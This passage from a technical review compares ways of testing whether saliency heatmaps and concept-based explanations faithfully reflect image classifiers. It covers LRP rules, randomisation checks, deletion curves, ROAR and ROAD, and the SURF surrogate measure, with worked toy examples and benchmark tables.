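Sixt and colleagues extended the test to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the neurons of each layer in turn. Most versions of LRP failed because of a property of matrices.

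Under the positive-only rule (*α* = 1, *β* = 0), each layer passes relevance down in fixed, non-negative shares. One can write the shares for a layer as a matrix *Z*, so the heatmap is

*Z*₁*Z*₂…*Z*ₙ*v*

where *v* selects the class. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70 percent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30 percent to the second, while the second passes on 40 and 60 percent. The table follows one unit of relevance from each of two classes.

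| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.56, 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.57, 0.43 |

Averaging at each layer makes the two explanations a little more alike, and after five layers they are practically identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices in the limit turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The class can then change only the heatmap's overall scale, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference.

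Negative shares can prevent the averaging. If each neuron passes 150 percent of its relevance to one neuron and −50 percent to the other, the difference between the two explanations doubles at every layer. Signed rules also produce noisier maps for this reason.

In VGG-16, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost indistinguishable. Sixt and colleagues also started from random vectors instead of classes. For nearly every modified rule, including the common choice of *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 by the early layers. The exceptions were LRP's basic rule and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions mix. This explains Gibaru and Nyiri's finding that three of four rules ranked the pixels identically for a network's top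 two classes.

Practitioners often keep the signs in the final layers and use an alpha-beta rule below them. Sixt and colleagues found that this helps only partly. In VGG-16, randomisation changed the maps, but mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker, while the details within each region stayed the same. In ResNet-50, combining the rules did not solve the problem, because the last convolutional layers have only a 7 by 7 grid and their filters overlap enough to average over most of it.

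### Objections to the randomisation test

Several of LRP's inventors co-wrote *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which reports that guided backpropagation and LRP do badly on tests that randomise the network but well on tests that cover parts of the image. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers blurred the 30 regions that scored highest in each heatmap. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules found regions that mattered more to the output than those found by gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients (which averages the gradient over images between a blank one and the real one).

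They attribute the discrepancy to the randomisation test. Its usual similarity measure, SSIM, depends on how two maps vary together within each patch. Two patterns of independent noise do not vary together, so a method that drew random dots would get a nearly perfect score on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

A faithful heatmap should also keep some of its structure after randomisation, because the lower layers still work. If they do not respond to the surface of a lake, no higher layer can use it, and it should stay unmarked. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of the same size. Binder and colleagues prove that, with random weights, the chance of the weaker group outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one is at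 most ½ − arctan(10)/*π*, or about 3 percent. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may barely affect the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer of ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the originals, so an unchanged heatmap was correct.

Binder and colleagues argue persuasively that the test can show whether randomisation affects a heatmap at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. The positive-only rules still fail, though, because they produce nearly the same heatmap for two different classes in the same trained network, without any randomisation. The good results with blurred regions are compatible with this failure, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object. A heatmap that marks whatever the network responds to will therefore usually mark the evidence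 for the predicted class too.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Covering parts of the image has become the most common test of faithfulness. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gave the test its standard form. The deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed from the full image, starting with those the heatmap ranks as most important. A good heatmap makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve plots the same probability as pixels are added in the same order to an empty or blurred image, and a larger area is better.

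In the toy head, for example, the four cells contribute 3 (top left), 0 (top right), 1 (bottom left) and −0.5 (bottom right) to zebra's lead over horse. The class activation map for zebra ranks the cells top left, bottom left, bottom right, top right. Removing them in that order changes the probability of zebra from 0.97 to 0.62, 0.38, 0.50 and 0.50, and the area under the curve is 0.56. The reverse order gives an area of 0.91.

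A map of the zebra evidence minus the horse evidence would remove the top-right cell before the bottom-right one and score 0.53. This beats the zebra map, even though that map divides the zebra logit exactly. The curve uses a probability, which also depends on the competing class, so it favours maps that show why the network chose one class over another. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that users often do want to know this, and propose curves that track the difference between two classes' probabilities.

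The two curves also favour different kinds of map. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp maps, while insertion begins far from any real image, where a map that spreads high scores widely restores more secondary evidence. The paper prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the image being explained. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), LRP with the epsilon rule tied for the best deletion score on ImageNet, at 0.014, compared with 0.044 for RISE. RISE did better on insertion, scoring 0.50 to LRP's 0.28. RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, averages random masks weighted by the classifier's score for what each leaves visible, and its maps are smooth.

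More seriously, removing pixels leaves an image unlike any in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval patch of pixels on a flat background as a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they replace pixels with a flat colour, because a good classifier can often recover a small blurred region from its surroundings. With either choice, the probability may still change because the image is unlike the training data, rather than because evidence was added or removed.

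### Retraining on the damaged images

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent. A new ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5 percent. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unlike those it was trained on, rather than from missing information.

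Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest from every training and test image. It then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better heatmap. They trained five networks for each condition, on three collections of photographs.

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random, and no better than an edge filter. Averaging the gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image did not help, but squaring them before averaging, or taking their variance, did much better than random removal. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why, though they noticed that the successful methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

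The shape of the removed area may explain most of the difference in accuracy after retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two masks that don't depend on the network, one of scattered random pixels and one of a single random rectangle, in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on photographs of 200 bird species.

| Share of image removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
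|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangular mask scores far better on ROAR than the scattered one, although neither contains any information about the classifier. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can reconstruct much of an image from scattered remaining pixels, but it can't reconstruct the inside of a large hole.

Song and colleagues then blurred finished heatmaps. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This casts doubt on Grad-CAM's good results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found Grad-CAM among the best methods under ROAR on CIFAR-10 and suggested that its smoothness might be the reason. Smoothing a rival method's maps raised their score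 to about the same level as Grad-CAM's.

ROAR also tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains, so it measures where the images hold information about the label rather than what a particular classifier used. For example, a perfectly faithful heatmap for one of the COVID-19 classifiers that relied on laterality markers would highlight those markers. But a new network trained on images without the markers could use the patients' positioning instead, and its accuracy might hardly fall. ROAR would then give the faithful heatmap a poor score.

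### When the mask reveals the class

Retraining introduces another error, because the new network can learn from where pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a grey patch on that side. A retrained network can use the patch to tell which side the object was on, so its accuracy stays high and the test wrongly scores the heatmap as poor.

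They separate this effect with an identity from information theory. If *C* is the class, *M* the mask and *x*′ the damaged image, then

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

where *I* is the amount of information that two quantities share, and a vertical bar means "given". The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, which is what the remaining pixels reveal about the class. The second is what the mask's shape reveals. The third offsets the second, but it is zero whenever one can see exactly where the holes are, as with flat grey.

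To hide the holes left by removed pixels, Rong and colleagues fill each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They found that retraining the classifier then barely changed the results, so their benchmark, ROAD (remove and debias), skips retraining. This saves up to 99 percent of the computing time and means that ROAD tests the same classifier that the heatmap explains. Its rankings also depended less on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first. But ROAD still favours smooth heatmaps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring the heatmaps improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

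### What to put in place of a removed patch

When the classifier isn't retrained, the deletion score depends heavily on what replaces the deleted patches. The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues showed this using black patches and attention masking, which leaves patches out of the transformer's computation. They also tried extreme white and the darkest value in each scan. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

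| Replacement for removed patches | Random order | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 |
| Extreme white | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 |
| None (attention masking) | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM's score hardly changes between black patches and attention masking, while the score for random order changes most. Grad-CAM's lead over random order is within the margin of error with black patches but large with attention masking. Extreme white is as far outside the normal range as extreme black but separates the methods better, so distance from the training data cannot fully explain why the differences are so small with black patches.

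Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's maps over the three possible diagnoses, using absolute gradients, so that the maps no longer depended on the class. Grad-CAM's score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, near the score for random order, while HiResCAM's stayed at about 0.42. Grad-CAM's advantage in this network seems to come from separating the classes rather than from finding regions that are important in general.

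The classifier was only 57 percent accurate, and the study covers one task. Attention masking is also unavailable in a convolutional network, whose filters need a complete grid of numbers. The nearest equivalent is the mask that HU-MCD passes through the layers. By contrast, Elisha and colleagues tested four architectures on three datasets and found the same trends whether the replacement was black, blur or noise. The choice of replacement therefore doesn't always change the result, but a researcher has to try several to find out.

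### Images with a known answer

Another way around the problem is to build a task where the deciding evidence is known. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combines two objects in one image, such as a shape and a digit, and trains one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. A faithful heatmap should mark a different object for each network. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both did this, and their maps also differed visibly from those of an untrained network.

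This is surprising for guided backpropagation, which failed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the last layers. A likely reason is that a network trained only on shapes doesn't need the digit and stops representing it in its early layers. A heatmap can then omit the digit even if it doesn't depend on the last layer. A network that recognises both objects is a harder case, because only its last layers determine which object counts towards a given class.

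Two larger benchmarks apply the same idea. CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek, pairs computer-drawn scenes of simple solids with questions such as what colour the small cube is. It measures how much of a heatmap falls on the objects the question concerns. This assumes that a network that answers correctly relied on those objects, which is reasonable, though not guaranteed, when many objects vary independently.

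FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), measures how much a classifier relies on each part of a bird. Each artificial species combines five parts, such as a beak and a tail, and a program can redraw any bird without one of them. The drop in the class score gives the importance of the missing part, which can then be compared with the importance the heatmap assigns to it. Training includes birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not an unfamiliar input to the classifier. The test covers only whole parts, so a heatmap could rank them correctly even if the classifier used only the colour of the beak.

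The dead-zone experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues is a stricter test, because the network's architecture prevents it from using the dead zone however it is trained, so Grad-CAM was wrong to highlight anything there. Such tests are best for exposing failures, since a method that passes on drawings of birds may still fail on X-rays, where the evidence is faint and spread out.

### What additive heatmaps cannot guarantee

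In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, properties that researchers usually consider virtues. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if its shares for the sum of two functions equal the sums of its shares for each function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

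The core of the argument can be shown with one pixel, *x*, which runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One classifier computes *f*(*x*) = *x*. Another rises to 2 at *x* = 0.5 and then falls back to 1. Both give 0 for black and 1 for white, so a complete method must assign a white pixel a share of 1 in both. Yet darkening the pixel slightly, to 0.9, lowers the first output to 0.9 and raises the second to 1.2. Nobody could tell from the share which will happen. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels. If the possible models are varied enough, as ReLU networks are, using the shares to infer how the output responds to changes in a feature can be no better than guessing.

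The theorem is about what a method can guarantee over all such models, so it does not show that integrated gradients fails on any particular trained network. It also leaves several ways out:

- A restricted class of models can escape it. In a layer followed only by a weighted sum, such as the toy head, the share and the activation together determine the effect of any change.
- The plain gradient is not complete, and it correctly gives the effect of a very small change. In the example it is 1 for the first classifier and −2 for the second.
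- Someone with a definite question can put it to the classifier directly, by changing the feature and running the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such repeated evaluation can do better than more elaborate methods.

The theorem does not directly cover Grad-CAM, because its final ReLU violates both conditions, or LRP's positive-only rule, which is not linear. This does not show that either method is faithful. Researchers should state the question they want to answer before choosing a method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a survey of failures. It traces many of them to choices that researchers left unstated, such as the baseline or how they altered the image.

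### Grad-CAM and its relatives

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues ran several of these tests in *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), using the same two convolutional networks, one trained on brain scans and the other on everyday photographs. The randomisation column shows how strongly the maps for brain scans still correlated with the originals after the researchers randomised only the classifier head. LayerCAM weights each cell separately but keeps only positive gradients, and Eigen-CAM uses the main pattern in the activations without reference to the class.

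| Method | Correlation after randomising | Brain scans: deletion | Brain scans: insertion | Photographs: deletion | Photographs: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.27 | 0.442 | 0.840 | 0.341 | 0.854 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.465 | 0.823 | 0.361 | 0.837 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.68 | 0.515 | 0.766 | 0.372 | 0.821 |
| LayerCAM | 0.92 | 0.492 | 0.806 | 0.371 | 0.813 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.00 | 0.556 | 0.706 | 0.573 | 0.640 |

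The tests largely agree on this question. The two methods whose maps depend most on the classifier head also have the best deletion and insertion scores, and Eigen-CAM, whose maps did not change at all with the head, has the worst. Whether a map's highest value falls on the object is weaker evidence of what the classifier relied on. LayerCAM placed its highest value inside the tumour in 31 percent of scans, compared with 20 percent for Grad-CAM, but LayerCAM would have marked nearly the same places with a head that could no longer classify anything.

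HiResCAM and Grad-CAM rank in the opposite order here from the breast MRI study. The differences are small, though, and Grad-CAM has the better deletion score on brain scans when the median is used instead of the mean. Draelos and Carin proved that the two heatmaps are identical when the head only averages each channel and takes a weighted sum. The heatmaps probably differ here because Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explained the activations before the last nonlinearity. Grad-CAM therefore has a fair record of responding to the class and finding regions that affect it, but a poor record of showing whether a particular marked spot had any influence.

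### Relevance propagation depends on the rule

LRP has done well in some tests and poorly in others. The epsilon rule had an excellent deletion score in the 2021 benchmark, on a par with DeepLIFT, but the closely related basic rule did little better than a random map in Gibaru and Nyiri's tests on VGG-16. Binder and colleagues found that several rules did well with blurred patches. These experiments used different networks, replacements and ways of combining a pixel's colour values, so their results do not contradict each other outright, but a good score in one setting does not guarantee a good score in another.

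The evidence against using the positive-only rule to explain a single class is much more consistent, since a proof and two sets of experiments on VGG-16 agree. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests reading such maps as pictures of the input information a network uses in its decision, not as a score for each pixel. On that reading, a positive-only map of a photograph with a cat and a dog can reasonably mark both animals. Positive-only maps would help a user notice that a network responds to a watermark, but not find out which class the watermark supports.

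Contrastive LRP tries to recover that information by subtracting one class's map from another's, but Sixt and colleagues found that this leaves the underlying problem in place. In their cat and dog example, the two maps were each rescaled to a maximum of 1, and the absolute differences between them, summed over the whole image, came to less than 0.0004.

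## Do discovered concepts reproduce the classifier's output?

An explanation based on discovered concepts lists how much of each concept an image contains and how important each concept is to a class. Researchers can test it by trying to compute the class scores from those two lists alone, using a function called a surrogate. If the explanation is faithful, a simple surrogate should give nearly the same scores as the classifier. Heatmaps usually have to be tested less directly, because they mark regions of an image without giving a rule for computing the class score from those marks.

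Suppose the three channels of the toy layer are the concepts. Their averages are 1.5 for stripes, 1 for legs and 2 for grass, and the zebra weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 give a logit of 5. An explanation finds the right concepts but reports their importances in reverse, as 0.5, 1 and 2. Weighting the averages by these importances gives 0.75 + 1 + 4 = 5.75. A measure based only on how well the concepts reproduce the activations shows no error, because the averages are unchanged and the classifier's own weights still give a logit of 5. But a reader of this explanation would think that grass supplies most of the zebra score, when it supplies a fifth.

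### Earlier measures

Kumar and Ahuja reviewed seven discovery methods and found that each was introduced with its own faithfulness test and that nobody had compared the tests. One of the seven, CDISCO, finds concepts using singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA.

| Method | What the test changes or rebuilds | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Paints the concept's pixels grey | Accuracy |
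| MCD | Fills in the concept's pixels from their surroundings | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Masks the concept's pixels through the layers | Accuracy |
| CDISCO | Paints pixels grey, or sets the concept's weights to zero | Classes that lose over 80% accuracy, or overall accuracy |
| CRAFT | Sets the concept's amount to zero and rebuilds the activations | The class's logit |
| ICE | Rebuilds the activations from the concepts | Agreement on the top class, and error in the correct class's logit |
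| ConceptSHAP | Rebuilds the activations with a trained network | Accuracy compared with the classifier's |

The first five tests delete concepts in order of importance and treat a larger drop as a sign of a more faithful explanation. Kumar and Ahuja reject this approach for much the same reasons that deleting pixels is unreliable. Setting a concept to zero may leave some of it behind or disturb other concepts, and the result may be unlike anything in the training data.

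These objections matter less when the classifier computes the score as a weighted sum of the concepts. In the earlier NMF example, striped legs contributed 5 to the zebra logit and legs in grass contributed 1.25. Setting the second concept to zero lowers the logit by exactly 1.25, whether or not a real image could produce the remaining activations. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves this whenever only linear steps lead from the concepts to the score. Removing a concept, adding it alone to a blank, and multiplying its amount by its gradient then all give the same contribution. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that importances computed in several of these ways get the best possible deletion and insertion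 scores at the second-to-last layer.

But the same results show another weakness of deletion: it tests whether the explanation ranks its own concepts correctly, but it cannot detect what those concepts leave out. Concepts that account for only half of the logit could still produce a perfect deletion curve.

Kumar and Ahuja also object to the surrogates used to test ICE and ConceptSHAP. They argue that a surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the calculation a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. Few readers could rebuild a layer's activations in their heads, and ConceptSHAP's surrogate is a network with about a million trained parameters. Neither surrogate uses the importances, so wrong importances do not affect the test results. Both tests also check only one class per image.

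Kůr and colleagues show how such measures are related:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error

The completeness error is the smallest error that any function of the concept amounts could achieve, and ConceptSHAP trains a network to try to find such a function. The fidelity error is the error left after rebuilding the activations and running the rest of the classifier on them, as in ICE's test. *L* limits how much the rest of the classifier can magnify a difference in the activations. For the toy layer's zebra logit, *L* is √(2² + 1² + 0.5²) = 2.29, so activations rebuilt to within 0.1 give a logit within 0.23 of the original.

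The bound guarantees little when the reconstruction is poor. At the last layer of a ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.57 for NMF, 0.54 for PCA and 0.66 for k-means. A low completeness error is also weak evidence by itself, because it shows only that the concepts carry the necessary information. A high error is more useful because it can indicate that concepts are missing. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that if completeness is too low, people who choose their own concepts for TCAV should label more of them.

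### SURF

Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). Its surrogate has the same form as a classifier's last layer:

*ŷ*ᵢ = Σₖ *α*ᵢₖ*u*ᵢₖ + *b*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢₖ is the amount of class *i*'s concept *k* in the image, *α*ᵢₖ is that concept's importance in the explanation, and *b*ᵢ is the classifier's constant for the class. Computing the sum requires no training. If the classifier does not pool its last grid, the sum also runs over the positions in the grid.

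SURF compares the result with the classifier's output in two ways. The logit error, SURF-MAE, is the average of |*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ| over all images and classes. For the probability error, SURF-EMD, one applies softmax to both sets of logits and calculates

½ Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*ᵢ|

for each image, then takes the average. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Kumar and Ahuja use both errors because logits have no fixed scale and probabilities depend mostly on the top class.

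The reversed importances show why the test needs many images. Suppose the explanation's horse importances are correct, and a second image contains only grass and has an average of 4.

| Image | Zebra logit, classifier | Zebra logit, surrogate | Logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, legs and grass | 5 | 5.75 | 0.375 | 0.015 |
| Grass only | 2 | 8 | 3 | 0.50 |

On the first image, the probability error is tiny because the classifier and the surrogate both give zebra a probability close to 100 percent. On the second, the classifier splits its probability between zebra and horse, while the surrogate gives zebra more than 99 percent.

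### Randomising the explanation

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja made three artificial ones whose order of faithfulness was clear. They used a ResNet-50 retrained on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. The perfect explanation gives each class one concept, the direction of that class's weight vector, and uses the vector's norm as the concept's importance. The second keeps these directions but replaces the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. The third randomises the directions as well. The table gives the probability error, averaged over ten runs, and the share of images on which the surrogate and the classifier agreed on the top class.

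| Surrogate | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's | 0.865 (9%) | 0.865 (9%) | 0.125 (98%) |
| ICE's | 0.000 (100%) | 0.000 (100%) | 0.882 (3%) |
| SURF | 0.000 (100%) | 0.862 (98%) | 0.883 (1%) |

Only SURF ranks the three explanations correctly. ICE's surrogate gives a perfect score even with random importances, as in the toy example, and ConceptSHAP's surrogate gives its best score to the fully random explanation. A trained surrogate can evidently predict the class from meaningless directions, much as a bottleneck's final layer can classify from random concepts.

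This supports the case against complex surrogates, though the check also favours SURF. The perfect explanation is the classifier's last layer, and SURF's surrogate has the same form, so it was almost certain to do well. ConceptSHAP may have done poorly on the perfect explanation because its training was unsuccessful, since the concept amounts it received were enough to determine every logit.

An explanation can have no error under SURF and still be uninformative, as in "The image is a zebra because it contains a lot of the zebra direction." Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend pairing the measure with a test of whether people can understand the concepts.

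### Seven methods on one network

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to the seven methods in the table below, using the same classifier and five concepts per class. Sparse autoencoders use one dictionary for all classes, so theirs had 505 entries in total, with five active at a time. The last row repeats the fully random explanation for comparison.

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class | Rank correlation over classes |
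|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Random explanation | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Four of them, including ICE, have a larger logit error than the random explanation, although ICE matches the classifier's top class 98.9 percent of the time.

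These results are compatible because agreement on the top class requires only that the explanation rank the classifier's top class first, by any margin. Suppose a classifier gives one class a probability of 90 percent and divides the rest equally among 100 others. An explanation gives that class a logit only 1 higher than the others, which are tied. Softmax then gives the class a probability of 2.6 percent, so the top class agrees even though the probability error is 0.87.

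Sparse autoencoders also had the lowest probability error on two other networks, with 0.567 on VGG11 and 0.226 on InceptionV3. ICE came second on VGG11, and MCD came second on InceptionV3. On a MobileNetV2 that predicts facial attributes, MCD's surrogate matched 96.6 percent of the classifier's predictions, while the sparse autoencoder's surrogate matched 81.9 percent.

Finding more concepts did not reliably reduce error. The errors of CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE fell only slightly or grew as the number of concepts increased, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was better than MCD only when both found few concepts, which qualifies its earlier advantage in a deletion test.

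### Why the errors are so large

Some of the error comes from the kind of importance each method reports. Kumar and Ahuja used Sobol indices as CRAFT's importances. A Sobol index is a share of the output's variance, so multiplying it by an amount does not give a contribution to the logit. In the NMF example, the amounts were 1 and 0.5, and the Sobol indices were 0.94 and 0.06. SURF's surrogate would give 0.97 instead of 6.25, even though the two concepts reproduce the activations exactly.

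The benchmark used TCAV to compute ICE's importances, which may have caused the same problem. According to Kůr and colleagues, ICE's own display shows each concept's weight for the class. In the example, those weights are 5 and 2.5, which recover the logit of 6.25. Kumar and Ahuja did compute importances from the classifier's weights for MCD and HU-MCD, which gave these methods an advantage.

A reader who receives only Sobol indices cannot work out the logit either, so the bad score is a fair criticism of what CRAFT displays. But better weights could correct the reported numbers without changing the concepts, and the benchmark does not distinguish this fault from a failure to find the right concepts.

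A larger part of the error probably comes from requiring every class's score to be right. Most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, but SURF uses those concepts to compute the class's score for every image. Suppose ICE explains zebras with two concepts, striped legs (2, 1, 0) and legs in grass (0, 1, 3), and the new image is an empty meadow with channel averages of (0, 0, 4). The closest non-negative fit is 1.2 units of legs in grass, which gives a zebra logit of 1.2 × 2.5 = 3, while the classifier's is 2.

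Kumar and Ahuja name this as a main cause of the errors. With 101 classes, 100 of the 101 terms in an image's logit error concern classes other than the predicted one. Whether that is a fair test depends on what the explanation claims. Zebra concepts do not need to work on fire engines to explain why a zebra photograph got a high zebra score. But explaining why the label was "zebra" and not "horse" requires accurate scores for both classes on the same image, which the usual explanations do not provide.

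Another source of error is MCD's remainder, the part of the activations its concepts miss. Kumar and Ahuja set it to zero because nobody can interpret it. In the earlier example, where MCD's concept covered stripes and legs, the surrogate would then give a zebra logit of 4 instead of 5. Leaving out the remainder still seems right, since a reader learns nothing from it if it is unnamed.

SURF applies only to the last linear layer. This makes the poor results more striking, because a weighted sum is the easiest part of a network to explain. But a good score would not show how the earlier layers, which do most of the computation, produced the activations. If there were a nonlinear step between the concepts and the output, even a perfect description of a layer could fail SURF's linear test.

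One possible remedy is to fit the concepts to the classifier's predictions as well as its activations. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and Clifford (2025) add a term to NMF that penalises the difference between the classifier's probabilities for the original activations and for the rebuilt ones. They report better faithfulness and sparsity than existing methods on three collections of photographs. Because FACE is trained to match predictions, it should do well on tests of how well it matches them, so it would be useful to check it with a surrogate that includes the importances.

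### Moving concepts between images

Tests that intervene on concepts can also work below the last layer. *Why Fake?* (2026) examines deepfake detectors. It splits a layer's activations into a base component and a list of concept amounts, combines the base of one example with the amounts of another, and runs the rest of the detector on the result. In 87.34 percent of cases, the prediction agreed with the example that supplied the concept amounts. Adding or removing concepts also corrected 99.8 percent of the misclassified examples.

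This is good evidence that the amounts contain most of the information the detector uses to decide. It does not show that any one concept has the right name or importance, because the swap moves all the amounts at once. The combined activations may also resemble no real example, which is the usual objection to deletion.

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) instead build a new image from pieces of real ones. For each ImageNet class, they find six concepts by applying NMF to activations weighted by their contribution to the class. They choose the image crop that best matches each concept, stack the six crops into one picture and check whether the classifier gives it that class's label. In a stricter version, they take crops only from images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. The table shows the share of the 1,000 classes for which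 the classifier gave the stacked picture the correct label.

| Network and layer | Crops from any image | Crops from images with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last convolutional layer | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-34, last convolutional layer | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, last convolutional layer | 72.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-50, earlier layer | 56.3% | 30.0% |

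For "basketball", the stricter version used crops from images labelled balloon, racket, volleyball (twice), wooden spoon and rugby ball. Together they made the ResNet-50 predict "basketball". This is stronger evidence than ACE's collages, whose pieces came from images of the class itself.

The test is useful partly because an explanation can fail it. Given the crops for "Alaskan malamute", a breed of sled dog, the classifier assigned that class a probability of only 0.14 and assigned 0.37 to "Eskimo dog". Herdt and Otero Baguer conclude that their explanation described a more generic dog. When they looked for concepts that separate malamutes from Siberian huskies, the new crops raised the probability of "Alaskan malamute" to 0.50.

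Success shows that the chosen crops are sufficient for the label, but it doesn't show that the classifier normally depends on those six concepts. Crops selected simply for their high class scores might also recover the label. The test also doesn't measure the concepts' relative importance, so an explanation that ranked the concepts in reverse order would score equally well.

### Is the named concept in the image?

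Even concepts that reproduce the output may have misleading names. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested this on bird images, using a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. Such a model computes concept scores from CAVs in a trained network, here a ResNet-18, and fits a linear layer to predict the classes from those scores. People chose the 112 concepts in advance, but the names they give to discovered concepts could also be misleading.

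The researchers ranked the concepts by contribution, which is the concept's score times its weight for the predicted class. The top concept was present in 49 percent of the images and in 55 percent of those the model classified correctly. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat".

This result may be less damaging than it looks, because a concept can contribute through its absence. CAV scores can be negative, and a negative score times a negative weight is a positive contribution. "White throat" could therefore rank first because the lack of one supports the label. The metric would count that as an error, although the actual mistake would be displaying the name without its sign.

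Aysel and colleagues also made a heatmap for each concept and checked whether its strongest region contained the centre of the right body part. A region covering a twelfth of the image contained it 13.3 percent of the time for the top concept, and one covering half the image succeeded 59 percent of the time. Regions placed uniformly at random would succeed about 8 and 50 percent of the time, so the maps do little better than chance. On one bird, for example, the map for "grey leg" covered the whole body.

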